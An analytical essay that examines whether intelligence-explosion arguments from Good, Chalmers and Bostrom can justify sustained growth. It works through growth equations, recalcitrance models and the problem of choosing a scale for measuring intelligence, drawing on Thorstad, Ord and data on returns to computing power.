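# Sustained growth assumptions in singularity arguments

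## What the singularity hypothesis says about growth

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI systems able to improve AI will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people, and that this will break the continuity of human history. An intelligence explosion is the period of accelerating growth that would bring AI to that level.

The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to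 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

Good's steps lead to better and better machines, but they don't establish how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. Suppose successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none reaches 2. Concluding that machines will soon be a thousand times better requires additional assumptions about growth.

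In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later tied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected between 2005 and 2030. The philosopher David Chalmers found that people used the word in several senses, from a loose one that covers any technological change too rapid to predict to a strict one that requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, prefers to use it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

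The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, states it more exactly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Building on earlier work by Eden and colleagues, he gives any singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and the discontinuity is a point after which humanity's fate depends on those agents. Some defenders hope for digital immortality, while others fear extinction. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level, but he disputes the claim about growth.

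One can accept some of these components without the rest. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they amount to a discontinuity.

### Four kinds of growth

"Growth" can mean relative growth, which is the percentage change in a quantity over a period, or absolute growth, which is the amount added. A machine that goes from 1 to 2 units of intelligence in a year has the same relative growth as one that goes from 2 to 4, and the same absolute growth as one that goes from 2 to 3. "Growth rate" conventionally means relative growth.

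Most of the curves in this debate come from a single equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as the standard starting point:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

Here *A* is an AI system's capability, the left-hand side is the rate at which it rises, and *k* is a positive constant. The growth exponent *p* (Ord calls it *r*) determines how strongly current capability feeds back into further improvement.

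With *p* = 0 there is no feedback and growth is linear, so the total increases by the same amount every year. The relative growth rate falls as the total rises, since going from 1 to 2 is a 100% gain and going from 10 to 11 is a 10% gain.

With *p* = 1, the gain is proportional to the level already reached, so growth is exponential. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 accelerates in absolute terms, adding 1, then 2, then 4, but its relative growth is constant at 100% per step. A growth rate is ordinarily understood as relative growth, so exponential growth is steady, and it is a mistake to use "exponential" to mean "faster and faster", as people often do.

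When *p* is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as capability rises, which makes growth hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Logistic growth needs one more term. Ord writes it as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

where *K* is a ceiling. While *A* is small compared with *K* the subtracted term hardly matters and the curve looks exponential. As *A* approaches *K* the two terms come to cancel out, and growth dies away, which gives the curve its S shape.

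The table follows one example of each kind. All four quantities start at 1 and stand at 2, or very nearly, after two years.

| Growth | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | about 2,000 years |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic (*p* = 2) | 2 | infinite | – | – | just under 4 years |
| Logistic (ceiling of 100) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 24 | 91 | never |

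After the first year, all four values lie between 1.3 and 1.5. An observer who had only early, slightly noisy data would struggle to tell the curves apart.

The hyperbolic row matches a scenario that Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996). In this scenario, computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one. The next two doublings take six months and three months, the tenth takes about a day and a half, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers points out that speed and intelligence are different, and that either could in principle explode without the other.

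Chalmers also notes that physical law would stop any such process short of infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite part to come true. Ord takes a hyperbolic model to describe some stretch of the curve, where it fits better than equally simple models. That stretch could be brief and still cover an enormous range of capability. In the speed explosion, for example, eight of the first ten doublings fall within the final year. So when defenders say that fast growth is *sustained*, the relevant measure is the number of doublings rather than the length of time.

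### From orders of magnitude to years

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a quantity growing exponentially takes about ten times its doubling time to rise a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude. At 2% a year, roughly the pace of a healthy rich economy, a quantity doubles every 35 years, so Thorstad puts the thousandfold rise at almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years instead, the same rise would take 20 years.

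Thorstad concludes that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and observes that most authors have something faster in mind. In the hyperbolic model of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles within 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. (A hyperbola with *p* = 2 and the same end date would need nine months for its first doubling, so Bostrom's curve has a somewhat different shape.)

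Whether exponential growth is too slow depends on what "quickly" means, and there is no agreement about that. Harris's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, takes it to mean years or months at most. Bostrom allows for anything from minutes to years. Chalmers stipulates "within decades" for the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman AI, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess. A doubling every two years would be fast enough for Chalmers's cautious version but not for the others.

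The doubling time can also matter as much as the shape of the curve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into AI development, adjusted upward for improvements in the algorithms. At that rate it rises a thousandfold every three years without any acceleration. Plain exponential growth can therefore cover three orders of magnitude in a short time if it is fast enough and lasts, while hyperbolic growth that stops after two doublings produces only a fourfold increase. Nobody has shown, however, that a thousandfold rise in effective compute makes an AI system a thousand times more intelligent.

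### How AI could improve AI

The singularity hypothesis attributes this growth to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. Ord uses the term whether people still do nearly all of the work, some of it or none, and even when the gains soon fizzle out. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement has begun. Ord's examples include an AI-designed method of multiplying matrices more efficiently and AI systems that help write the code for new ones. So the fact that it is happening doesn't show that an explosion will follow.

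Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops in which AI improvements could lead to further improvements. In the software loop, AI systems find better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a trained model. The central case is the full automation of research and engineering at a leading AI company. This loop needs no new chips. The main delay is training a new model, which takes around three months, although some refinements to an already trained model are much faster.

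AI systems could also take over the research that firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML do to improve chips. Better chips would then run more and better AI researchers, which would improve the chips again. This chip technology loop doesn't require more factories, but existing factories have to adopt each new design and then produce enough chips to matter, which takes many months.

The last loop is chip production. Robots and AI systems mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, which increases the number of chips. New factories take years to build.

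Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate software research first, since the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can study their own workflows. They expect chip production to come last because it depends on robotics, where progress has been slow. They expect each feedback loop to add to the earlier ones, and an explosion might need only software, software and chip technology, or all three. If the software loop stalled after a few orders of magnitude, growth could pick up again later through chips, though with longer delays. Doubts about whether software alone can sustain the growth are therefore not yet reasons to doubt the other routes, though a defender who relies on chip production must accept somewhat less sudden growth.

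### Defenders and doubters

Thorstad lists Good, Solomonoff, Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as defenders of the hypothesis, along with what he calls a nontrivial minority of present-day AI researchers. Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. Yudkowsky treats it as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

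Some recent authors use the same vocabulary for weaker claims. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold of speed, and they would count a single large speedup in AI researchers' progress as an intelligence explosion even if progress then accelerated no further. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress packed into a few years. That would be momentous, but a quantity that grows by 2% a year rises only about sevenfold in a century, less than one order of magnitude, and the paper is considering progress in technology at large, not machine intelligence. Evidence strong enough to support these claims may be far too weak to support the singularity hypothesis.

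Sceptics of the singularity have never been a unified group. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, describes scepticism as a running reaction to many different arguments about technology. One of its examples is the philosopher Margaret Boden, who emphasised the obstacles between existing AI and anything like general intelligence, and so doubted whether the process would start. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), objects that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the choice of scale, since the same growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil's extrapolations, found that a logistic curve, or S-curve, fits better than an exponential one, and that the growth of complexity in the universe should have peaked around 1990.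 The complexity of the universe may be hard to measure, but the worry about S-curves doesn't depend on measuring it.

Thorstad's objection is the most useful here because he concedes so much. He can accept that AI improves AI, and even that its growth is accelerating now, and still ask for a reason to think that high growth rates will continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. Good's argument gives no reason to believe this persistence claim. A defender needs a unit in which "a thousand times more intelligent" means something. For growth to stay fast that long, research must keep producing enough progress for the effort put into it as the easy discoveries run out, and no single slow input can hold up the rest. Each round of improvement must also stay short, and physical limits must leave room for many more rounds.

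## Why growth that is accelerating now may not last

With its growth assumptions filled in, the argument for the singularity hypothesis runs like this:

1. AI systems can improve AI systems.
2. The intelligence of AI systems is now growing at an accelerating rate.
3. Growth stays fast while their intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.
4. So AI systems soon become far more intelligent than people.

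The argument depends almost entirely on its third step, the persistence claim. If that claim is true and AI starts out near the human level, the conclusion follows whether or not growth is accelerating today. The second step, that growth is accelerating now, matters only as a reason to believe the third. Thorstad thinks it is a weak reason, because rapid growth often slows, as world population growth has.

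A few years of accelerating growth don't show that fast growth will last. Suppose a measure of intelligence starts at 1 and grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third, reaching 1.85. If the growth rate keeps doubling every year, the measure passes 1,000 in the eighth year. If the rate stays at 40%, the measure passes 1,000 in the 22nd year. If the rate instead halves every year, to 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, the measure never gets past 2.7. The first three years are the same in all three cases. The second case also shows that fast growth can last without continuing to accelerate.

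### Accelerated and accelerating growth

Growth is *accelerated* when its rate has jumped to a higher level, and *accelerating* when its rate is still rising. An economy that goes from 2% growth a year to 10% and stays there has had accelerated growth. But its growth is exponential again, and at 10% a year its output would take more than 70 years to rise a thousandfold. The persistence claim differs from both because it is about how much a quantity will grow while the rate stays high.

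A single jump in the speed of research can be momentous even if no further acceleration follows. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human ones is that they think a million times faster. They could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. That speedup raises the pace of research once, and the pace then stays constant. Whether the scientists could then make their successors thousands of times more intelligent depends on how much each further century of work adds. MIRI also allows that their speed may matter less where a discovery needs something slow, such as the construction of a particle accelerator.

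The three claims need different evidence. Comparing average growth before and after some date is enough to detect a jump, but the result can be the same whether the rate rose once or is still rising. Distinguishing these cases requires several successive growth rates from the later period. Even a long run of rising rates covers only levels that AI has already reached, and growth laws that give the same rates at all of those levels can give different rates at higher ones.

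### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers builds lasting growth into a premise instead of inferring it from present growth. This premise, the proportionality thesis, holds that gains in intelligence, or gains of some particular kind, "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

His formal version makes this exact. Let *G*(*x*) be the capacity of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest capacity of any system that *x* can create. For any two systems *a* and *b* of the relevant kind, where *a* has the greater capacity, the thesis requires that

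$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose that people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. This machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as people, so the best machine it can build is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best one people can build. The second machine is therefore at least 1.21 times as intelligent as people, the third at least 1.33 times, and so on. The 49th machine is at least a hundred times as intelligent as people, and the 73rd at least a thousand times.

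Chalmers loosens the word "always", which is stronger than the argument needs. The thesis can hold for just one class of AI systems and for a limited number of generations, such as 100, if these are enough to reach superintelligence. He first describes the step between generations as a fixed difference and then suggests a fixed ratio. After 100 steps, adding a tenth of the starting level each time gives 11 times that level, while multiplying by 1.1 each time gives almost 14,000 times.

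The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. If each took a year, the machines in the example would improve by a steady 10% a year, and the thousandfold rise would take 73 years. To get a quick explosion, Chalmers adds that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each step will take much less time than the step from people to the first such machine.

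Chalmers argues for the thesis itself only briefly. He expects a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence to bring breakthroughs that improve the next generation by significantly more than 10%. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average human. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing's abilities led to a computer and the average human's led to nothing important.

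Thorstad objects that this example covers only one moment. A sceptic can agree that a slightly better designer once produced a much better design in computing, and still doubt that this continues through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also comes from a time that favours Chalmers's case, since the field was new when Turing worked in it and most of the easy ideas had not yet been found.

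The comparison also can't show how much harder the work becomes from one generation to the next. Turing and his average contemporary faced the same stock of undiscovered ideas, whereas the fiftieth machine in the series would face only the ideas that the first 49 had not found.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching from intelligence to design ability partway through the argument. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer, so it isn't clear that extra intelligence enabled him to design one. Using design ability throughout doesn't fix the argument, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

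Chalmers has a good answer to the charge that he conflates the two. His argument works with any capacity that amplifies itself, and he offers programming ability as a candidate. Unlike Turing's computers, present AI systems help write the code for their successors. Researchers could therefore try to measure whether a gain in programming ability brings a proportionate gain in the next system. This would measure the right quantity, but only at levels that AI has already reached.

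Chalmers's best reply is that diminishing returns need not prevent large gains in intelligence. In the version he describes, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain, and the machines level off about 21% above where they started. But suppose the first generation doubles intelligence and each later percentage gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (100%, 90%, 81% and so on). Returns diminish at every step and the proportionality thesis is false, yet the machines end up at about 3,500 times the starting level. If each gain is a fifth smaller than the last, they reach only about 57 times that level. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink, and the Turing comparison gives no estimate of that.

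Chalmers also has a fallback argument, that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) gives the example of a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so even with hundreds of copies working in parallel, speed would have to grow by about eight orders of magnitude. The fallback therefore still assumes sustained growth, in speed rather than intelligence, and that assumption still needs support.

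In his 2012 paper, which replies to 26 commentaries on the original article, Chalmers calls the thesis the key issue and regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it. He suspects that the success of his arguments and the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that intelligence so far beyond ours is possible.

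One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, came close to raising this issue when he pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it improves on its creator by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but the definitions can't guarantee that such a machine will exist. Chalmers accepts that a critic can still question whether it will, and this was surely McDermott's real worry.

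The same paper contains a parody of Good's argument that Chalmers heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. Chalmers says that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the brain's limits may cause diminishing returns. He thinks a defender of Good's argument can argue that AI design differs from teaching in these respects. The defender needs to do so because the two arguments have the same form, and that form isn't enough to show that a teaching explosion would happen.

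### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, goes further than Chalmers and writes down an equation for growth over time. Optimization power, *O*, is the amount of design effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, *R*, is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Intelligence, *I*, then grows at the rate

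$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The effort comes partly from the system itself and partly from outside, from the people working on the project and the rest of the world. At first the outside share is much larger. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own share becomes the larger one.

Bostrom begins by assuming that recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and that the system supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, so that *O* = *I*. This gives *dI*/*dt* = *I*/*k*, which is exponential growth. So even if a system uses all its intelligence to improve itself, its growth rate stays constant unless something else changes. The doubling time might still be extremely short, and he mentions seconds in some scenarios. Constant recalcitrance could then be enough for the singularity hypothesis, provided it stays constant over the whole range.

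To get hyperbolic growth, recalcitrance has to fall. Bostrom supposes that before the crossover a constant outside effort, *c*, doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. This is exponential growth, so *dI*/*dt* = *cI*. Since the effort is only *c*, recalcitrance must equal 1/*I*: each time the system becomes twice as intelligent, adding another unit takes half the effort. He then lets this pattern continue past the crossover, where the system adds its own effort to the outside effort:

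$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I) \times I$$

Once *I* is much larger than *c*, the right-hand side is nearly *I*², the hyperbolic law with a growth exponent of 2.

The outside effort explains why Bostrom's numbers differ from those of the simple hyperbola. At the crossover *I* equals *c*, and the solution, with *t* in months, is

$$\frac{I}{c + I} = \frac{1}{2} \times 2^{t/18}$$

Intelligence has doubled when the left-hand side is 2/3, after 7.5 months, and becomes infinite when the left-hand side reaches 1, after 18 months. Thorstad therefore reports both figures correctly. (Intelligence has risen a thousandfold after 17.97 months, which Bostrom gives as 17.9.) If the growth rate were proportional to *I*² alone and intelligence still became infinite after 18 months, the first doubling would take nine months, because this law leaves out the outside researchers, who still supply half the effort at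 the crossover. If those researchers stopped work at the crossover, the first doubling would take 13 months and intelligence would become infinite after 26.

The falling recalcitrance matters far more than the outside effort. All the cases in the table start at Bostrom's crossover and differ only in recalcitrance after that point.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
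|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling as 1/*I* (Bostrom's case) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays at its crossover value | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Falls as 1/*I* until a tenfold rise, then stays constant | 7.5 months | 27 months |
| Falls as 1/*I* until a tenfold rise, then rises in proportion to *I* | 7.5 months | 23 years |

In Bostrom's case, improving a system that is a thousand times more intelligent than it was at the crossover must take one-thousandth as much effort per unit as it did at the crossover. This is the persistence claim in mathematical form, and nothing in the equation supports it. The third row should still worry a sceptic, because even if recalcitrance fell only while intelligence rose tenfold and then stayed constant, a thousandfold rise would take little more than two years. The last row matches Bostrom's case exactly until intelligence has risen tenfold, more than 15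 months after the crossover, but reaching a thousandfold rise then takes another 21 years.

Bostrom describes both of his scenarios as "intended for illustration only", expects the pattern to break down near the physical limits of information processing if not sooner, and says that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is not yet well known. When the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value, MIRI replied that the equations are only a toy model. Bostrom concludes from them that strong feedback after the crossover tends to make the rise faster than it would otherwise have been. This claim about a higher growth rate is quite plausible, but it could be true even of a process that stalls after two doublings.

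### Moore's law and one-off gains

Bostrom defends the 18-month doubling as realistic because it is roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years or, in the version Bostrom uses, that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the history fits neither of Bostrom's assumptions. Effort wasn't constant, since economists estimate that research on chips grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and hardware capacity doubled, not intelligence.

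These two corrections have very different effects. To estimate the effect of correcting for effort, we can treat intelligence as simply the number of transistors. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies that number by about three million. The effort per added unit would have fallen by the same factor if total effort had stayed constant, but total effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort per added unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. Recalcitrance then falls roughly as 1/*I*^0.8 instead of 1/*I*, and the growth exponent drops from 2 to about 1.8, so growth is still hyperbolic.

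Thorstad concludes that the evidence points to increasing recalcitrance even for hardware. Doubling a chip's capacity did take more and more effort, but Bostrom's equation uses the effort needed to add one unit of capacity, which fell sharply. Bostrom was wrong to assume that this effort stays constant, but the error doesn't undermine his growth curve.

The case for an explosion is weaker if intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to transistor counts. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of transistors instead adds a fixed amount of intelligence, then intelligence rose by equal amounts in equal times while research effort grew eighteenfold, so recalcitrance also rose eighteenfold. If that trend continued, a system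 supplying its own effort in Bostrom's equation would grow more slowly than an exponential. The same data on chips and researchers can therefore support either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how one converts transistors into intelligence.

Bostrom also gives more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. A system that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. A successful project could buy more computers, which might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and customized chips might add one or two more. He also imagines an AI with two subsystems, one that uses specialized techniques and one that reasons generally. While the general subsystem is weaker, its improvements don't affect the system's overall performance. Once it overtakes the specialized one, the whole system suddenly starts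 improving as fast as the general subsystem does.

Thorstad thinks several of these scenarios could plausibly bring improvements, but sees no reason to think those improvements would be rapid, powerful and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* adds that unused hardware and unread text offer only one-time gains, and that AI developers have probably used up both already. The two-subsystem case is likewise a one-time jump to a higher rate, since nothing in it makes the general reasoner itself improve faster than before.

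One-off gains could still be large. Increasing computing power by several orders of magnitude would match the thousandfold rise in question, although the rise would be in an input and not in intelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that this extra computing power may not be available if the first human-level AI comes from a large project that already runs on expensive supercomputers. The reading-group post concludes that the case for fast growth therefore has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. But extra effort from the system itself produces only exponential growth when recalcitrance is constant, and slower than exponential growth when recalcitrance rises.

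### What would support the third premise

Sometimes there is a good reason to expect a growth rate to last. The owner of a savings account with a fixed interest rate can predict its growth even at balances it has never reached, because the contract sets the same rate for every balance. Without the contract, the account's past growth would be much weaker evidence of how it will grow.

A defender of the singularity hypothesis needs a reason to expect growth to continue. It might be an explanation of why machine design keeps yielding large improvements after the designers have used up the easier ones. It could also be an estimate of how quickly the yield declines, along with a reason to trust that estimate. Either one must apply to systems far more intelligent than any yet observed, though it needn't hold without limit.

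## What "orders of magnitude more intelligent" means, and how many the argument needs

The persistence claim is about intelligence rising a thousandfold or more, so it assumes that intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied. Ranking systems by intelligence isn't enough to establish how many times more intelligent one is than another. Suppose everyone agreed that system C is more intelligent than B, and B more intelligent than A. Scoring A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3 fits this ranking, and so does scoring them as 1, 10 and 1,000. C would be three times as intelligent as A on the first scale and a thousand times as intelligent on the second.

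One rod is ten times as long as another if ten copies of the shorter rod, laid end to end, match the longer one. Nobody has found a similar operation for intelligence. Combining ten minds doesn't reliably make one that is ten times as intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Hutter (2012) sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

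Even a complete and undisputed ranking of AI systems by intelligence would not settle which numbers to assign to them. Ord treats this as a separate problem from the more familiar disagreement over what intelligence is, and he thinks far fewer people have noticed it. AI developers usually test many separate abilities, whereas the researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system acquires new ones. People who agree on a definition still have to weigh different abilities against each other before they can rank the systems.

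### One record of progress on three scales

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the playing strength *s* in a statistical model called the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the odds that player *a* beats player *b* are simply the ratio of their strengths:

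$$\text{odds} = \frac{s_a}{s_b}, \qquad \text{Elo} = 400\log_{10}s + \text{constant}$$

A player with ten times the strength of another is therefore 400 Elo points ahead.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. On average, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. The table applies this average to a program that starts level with a fixed opponent. The last column gives the program's share of the points against that opponent, counting a draw as half a point.

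| Computing power | Elo gain | Strength | Score against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,210 | 1,059 | 99.9% |

If computing power grows exponentially, the rows are equally far apart in time. The program's progress is then linear in Elo points and exponential in strength, while its score levels off. Ord complains that papers call progress in chess merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally have called it exponential.

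But describing the growth as exponential does little to help a defender of the singularity hypothesis. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, which means their strength grew by about 24% a year. Over the 62 years of the data, that adds up to almost six orders of magnitude. By this measure, chess programs have already improved much more than a thousandfold, and human history went on as before. A steeper scale would make the growth look faster, but a thousandfold rise on it would mean less.

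### Does intelligence keep pace with computing power?

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis looks plausible partly because processing speed, memory and similar quantities have grown so quickly. If intelligence rose in proportion to them, exponential growth in intelligence would only require present trends to continue. He thinks intelligence grows sublinearly, or less than in proportion to these quantities.

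His main evidence is a study by Thompson and colleagues that covers five fields. With each tenfold increase in computing power, Go programs gained 246 Elo points, almost the same as chess programs. In weather forecasting, the same increase went with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the average error of temperature forecasts. Programs that predict the shapes of protein molecules gained 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In oil exploration, the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that struck oil rose by 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, leaving aside the effect of depletion. As the easier sites ran out, BP's success rate with a given amount of computing fell by 14 points a year, so a tenfold increase in computing power made up for about three years of depletion.

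Some of these results are firmer than others. The protein result rests on five models, because only five of some 200 papers gave enough information about the computing power they used. Thompson and colleagues also planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because of sparse or unreliable data. The weather data are much better. Computing power accounts for 94% of the variation in the accuracy of three-day forecasts, compared with 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs.

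Thorstad also uses the 33-millionfold rise in transistor counts. He asks anyone who says that computers became 33 million times more intelligent to explain the sense of "intelligence" in which this is true, and then to show that intelligence in this sense does what the singularity hypothesis requires. For example, they would have to explain why a thousand times more of it would make a system proportionally better at designing AI, or give it almost godlike powers. He does not claim that talk of such increases in intelligence is meaningless.

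Ord's point about scales weakens part of this objection. Thorstad writes that exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear growth in performance" on almost any metric. Chess programs' Elo ratings fit this claim, but their strength has grown faster than linearly. In three of the other fields, the measures have limits that would have prevented them from showing exponential growth for long. A protein score of 50 can double only once before it reaches the maximum of 100, a drilling success rate can't exceed 100%, and a forecast error can't fall below zero. A rise in a protein score from 50 to 99 is less than a doubling, but it reduces the distance from a perfect prediction fiftyfold. Thorstad invites defenders to supply other metrics that consistently show exponential growth, and they can do so with little effort by rescaling the existing ones.

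He also concludes, mistakenly, that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is correct if intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, as Elo does, but not for sublinear growth in general. Judging by the chess figures, strength rises roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. This is sublinear, but exponential growth in computing power still produces exponential growth in strength. If computing power doubles every two years, strength doubles every 3.3 years. A thousandfold rise in strength then takes 33 years instead of 20 and requires about 90,000 times as much computing power.

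Weather forecasting is a harder case for the defender. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, while the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. A defender could choose a scale on which forecasting ability has exploded, but the forecasts would be no more accurate. Farmers and electricity companies care about the error in degrees. If the powers of a superintelligent system depend on results like these, changing the unit of intelligence doesn't make the system more powerful.

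The study measures returns to computing power, but a self-improving AI system might find better algorithms instead. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with far more computing power. So Thorstad's evidence shows that extra computing power alone brings modest practical gains in some fields, but it is weaker evidence about what better designs could achieve.

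### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about growth don't depend on the choice between a scale and its logarithm. Ord's main example is *singular* growth, which goes to infinity by a finite date.

In the speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. A logarithmic scale measures speed by the number of doublings, which reaches 1 after two years, 2 after three and 3 after three and a half, and also becomes infinite after four. If a measure grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and if either does so by a certain date, the other does too.

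Growth that is faster than exponential, but never becomes infinite at a finite date, can become linear after taking logarithms. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and is squared every year goes 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Its base-2 logarithm, which counts the doublings from 1, goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exponential growth. Taking the base-2 logarithm again gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear growth.

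The equations give the same result. Let *A* be one measure of intelligence and let *B* be its natural logarithm. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{dB}{dt} = k$$

so exponential growth turns into linear growth. But

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2 \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{dB}{dt} = ke^B$$

and both of these still reach infinity on the same date.

Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Researchers can use any measure from a group of similar ones to find out whether growth is singular, without first agreeing on which is the true measure of intelligence.

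The singularity hypothesis predicts a finite rise of several orders of magnitude. The size of that rise depends on the unit, since a thousandfold rise on one scale is an addition of three units on its base-ten logarithm. Ord's result applies to a different part of the curve, which few people take literally.

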